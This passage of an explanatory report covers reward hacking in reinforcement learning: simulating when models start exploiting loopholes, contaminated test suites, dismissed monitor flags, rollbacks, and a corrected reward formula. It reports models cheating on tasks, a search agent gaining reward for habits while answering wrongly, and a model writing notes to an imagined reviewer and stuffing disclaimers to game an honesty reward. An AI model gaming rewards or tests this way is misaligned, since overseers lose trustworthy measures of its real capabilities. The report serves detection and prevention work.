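Deng and colleagues estimated the size of these adjustments by fitting the simulator to 10 real runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset for eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict the onset in five others gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies so much from run to run. The simulator also ranked the eight plans better, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

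The starting rate of cheating was a poor predictor of when the onset would come, since some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach it. More attempts per problem tended to bring the onset forward. If a model cheats 2% of the time, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of including at least one cheat and 64 attempts have a 73% chance, so the exploit turns up sooner in training.

The order of the problems also affected when the onset came. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, where few honest solutions competed with the cheats. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to help choose four orders, which delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones and slightly improved honest accuracy before it.

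The method has been tested on only two loopholes, both with cheats that a program can detect, and the planned run has to draw on the same pool of problems as the earlier runs. It predicts the onset of cheating, but cheating may start to harm performance well before then. In Beigi and colleagues' coding run, true performance peaked about 80 steps before the cheating rate reached 40%. A company could use the predicted onset to decide when to test more often, and should begin doing so well before that point.

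### Contaminated suites and ignored alarms

A test suite can give misleading scores if the model has already seen its questions. If the questions appear in the reinforcement learning data, the model may remember the answers, and its score will stay steady while the skill declines. If they were in the original training text, the starting score may be too high, and a later drop may mean only that the model has forgotten some memorised answers.

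Newly written questions avoid both problems, and reworded versions of old questions help reveal them. CapTrack includes reworded questions about mathematics and general knowledge. If the score falls on the reworded questions but not on the originals, the model may be answering some of the originals from memory.

The suite can also become another proxy, even if nobody trains on it directly. If the company tests 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the best score, it favours checkpoints that were lucky on those questions. Verma chose a search agent after testing it on about 36 questions per dataset. It scored 66.7% on one set of trivia questions and 41.7% on another, but only 55.6% and 35.0% when retested on 500 questions each. A larger suite reduces this effect, and a second suite that nobody uses to make decisions during training gives a fairer final score.

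People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors had flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Those monitors were designed to detect faulty tasks rather than capability loss, but a three-point drop on a translation test would be at least as easy to explain away. Writing down thresholds before the run makes such a drop harder to dismiss, especially if overruling a threshold requires a retest.

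### What to do when a score falls

The simplest response is to stop training and keep the best checkpoint. This requires nothing extra, but it gives up any improvement that further training would have brought. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed that a cautious stopping rule can give up a lot of improvement.

If scores on the held-out suite are falling while bug fixing, measured with the loopholes closed, is still improving, the most likely cause is ordinary forgetting. The company can then mix practice at the lost skills into the remaining training. This practice takes up part of every batch and mainly protects the skills the company thought to include.

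If the model fixes fewer bugs with the loopholes closed while its reward rises, more training on the same reward could worsen the decline. The company can roll the model back to a checkpoint from before the decline began. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding many disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic acted because of these signs of reward hacking, and does not report that the model had lost any skill. Before resuming, it also changed the training tasks to keep the model from relearning these habits.

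A rollback may only postpone the problem if the underlying fault isn't fixed. After the search agent collapsed at step 1,302, Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off, and doubled the limit. The agent collapsed again at step 1,416. The actual fault was that the agent could earn points for good habits even when its answer was wrong.

Verma corrected the reward by making those points depend on the answer. If F is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer matches the reference, and H is the total for good habits, the new reward is

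F + F × sigmoid(F) × H,

where the sigmoid function rises from 0.50 at F = 0 to 0.73 at F = 1. Suppose H is 0.5. A completely wrong answer used to earn 0.5 and now earns nothing, while a perfect answer earns 1.37. According to Verma, this stopped the agent from raising its reward by getting worse. But if the model almost never gives a correct answer, the new reward is nearly always zero and provides little to learn from.

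Correcting rewards takes longer when there are many of them. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During that time, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and returned them to use only after fixing them.
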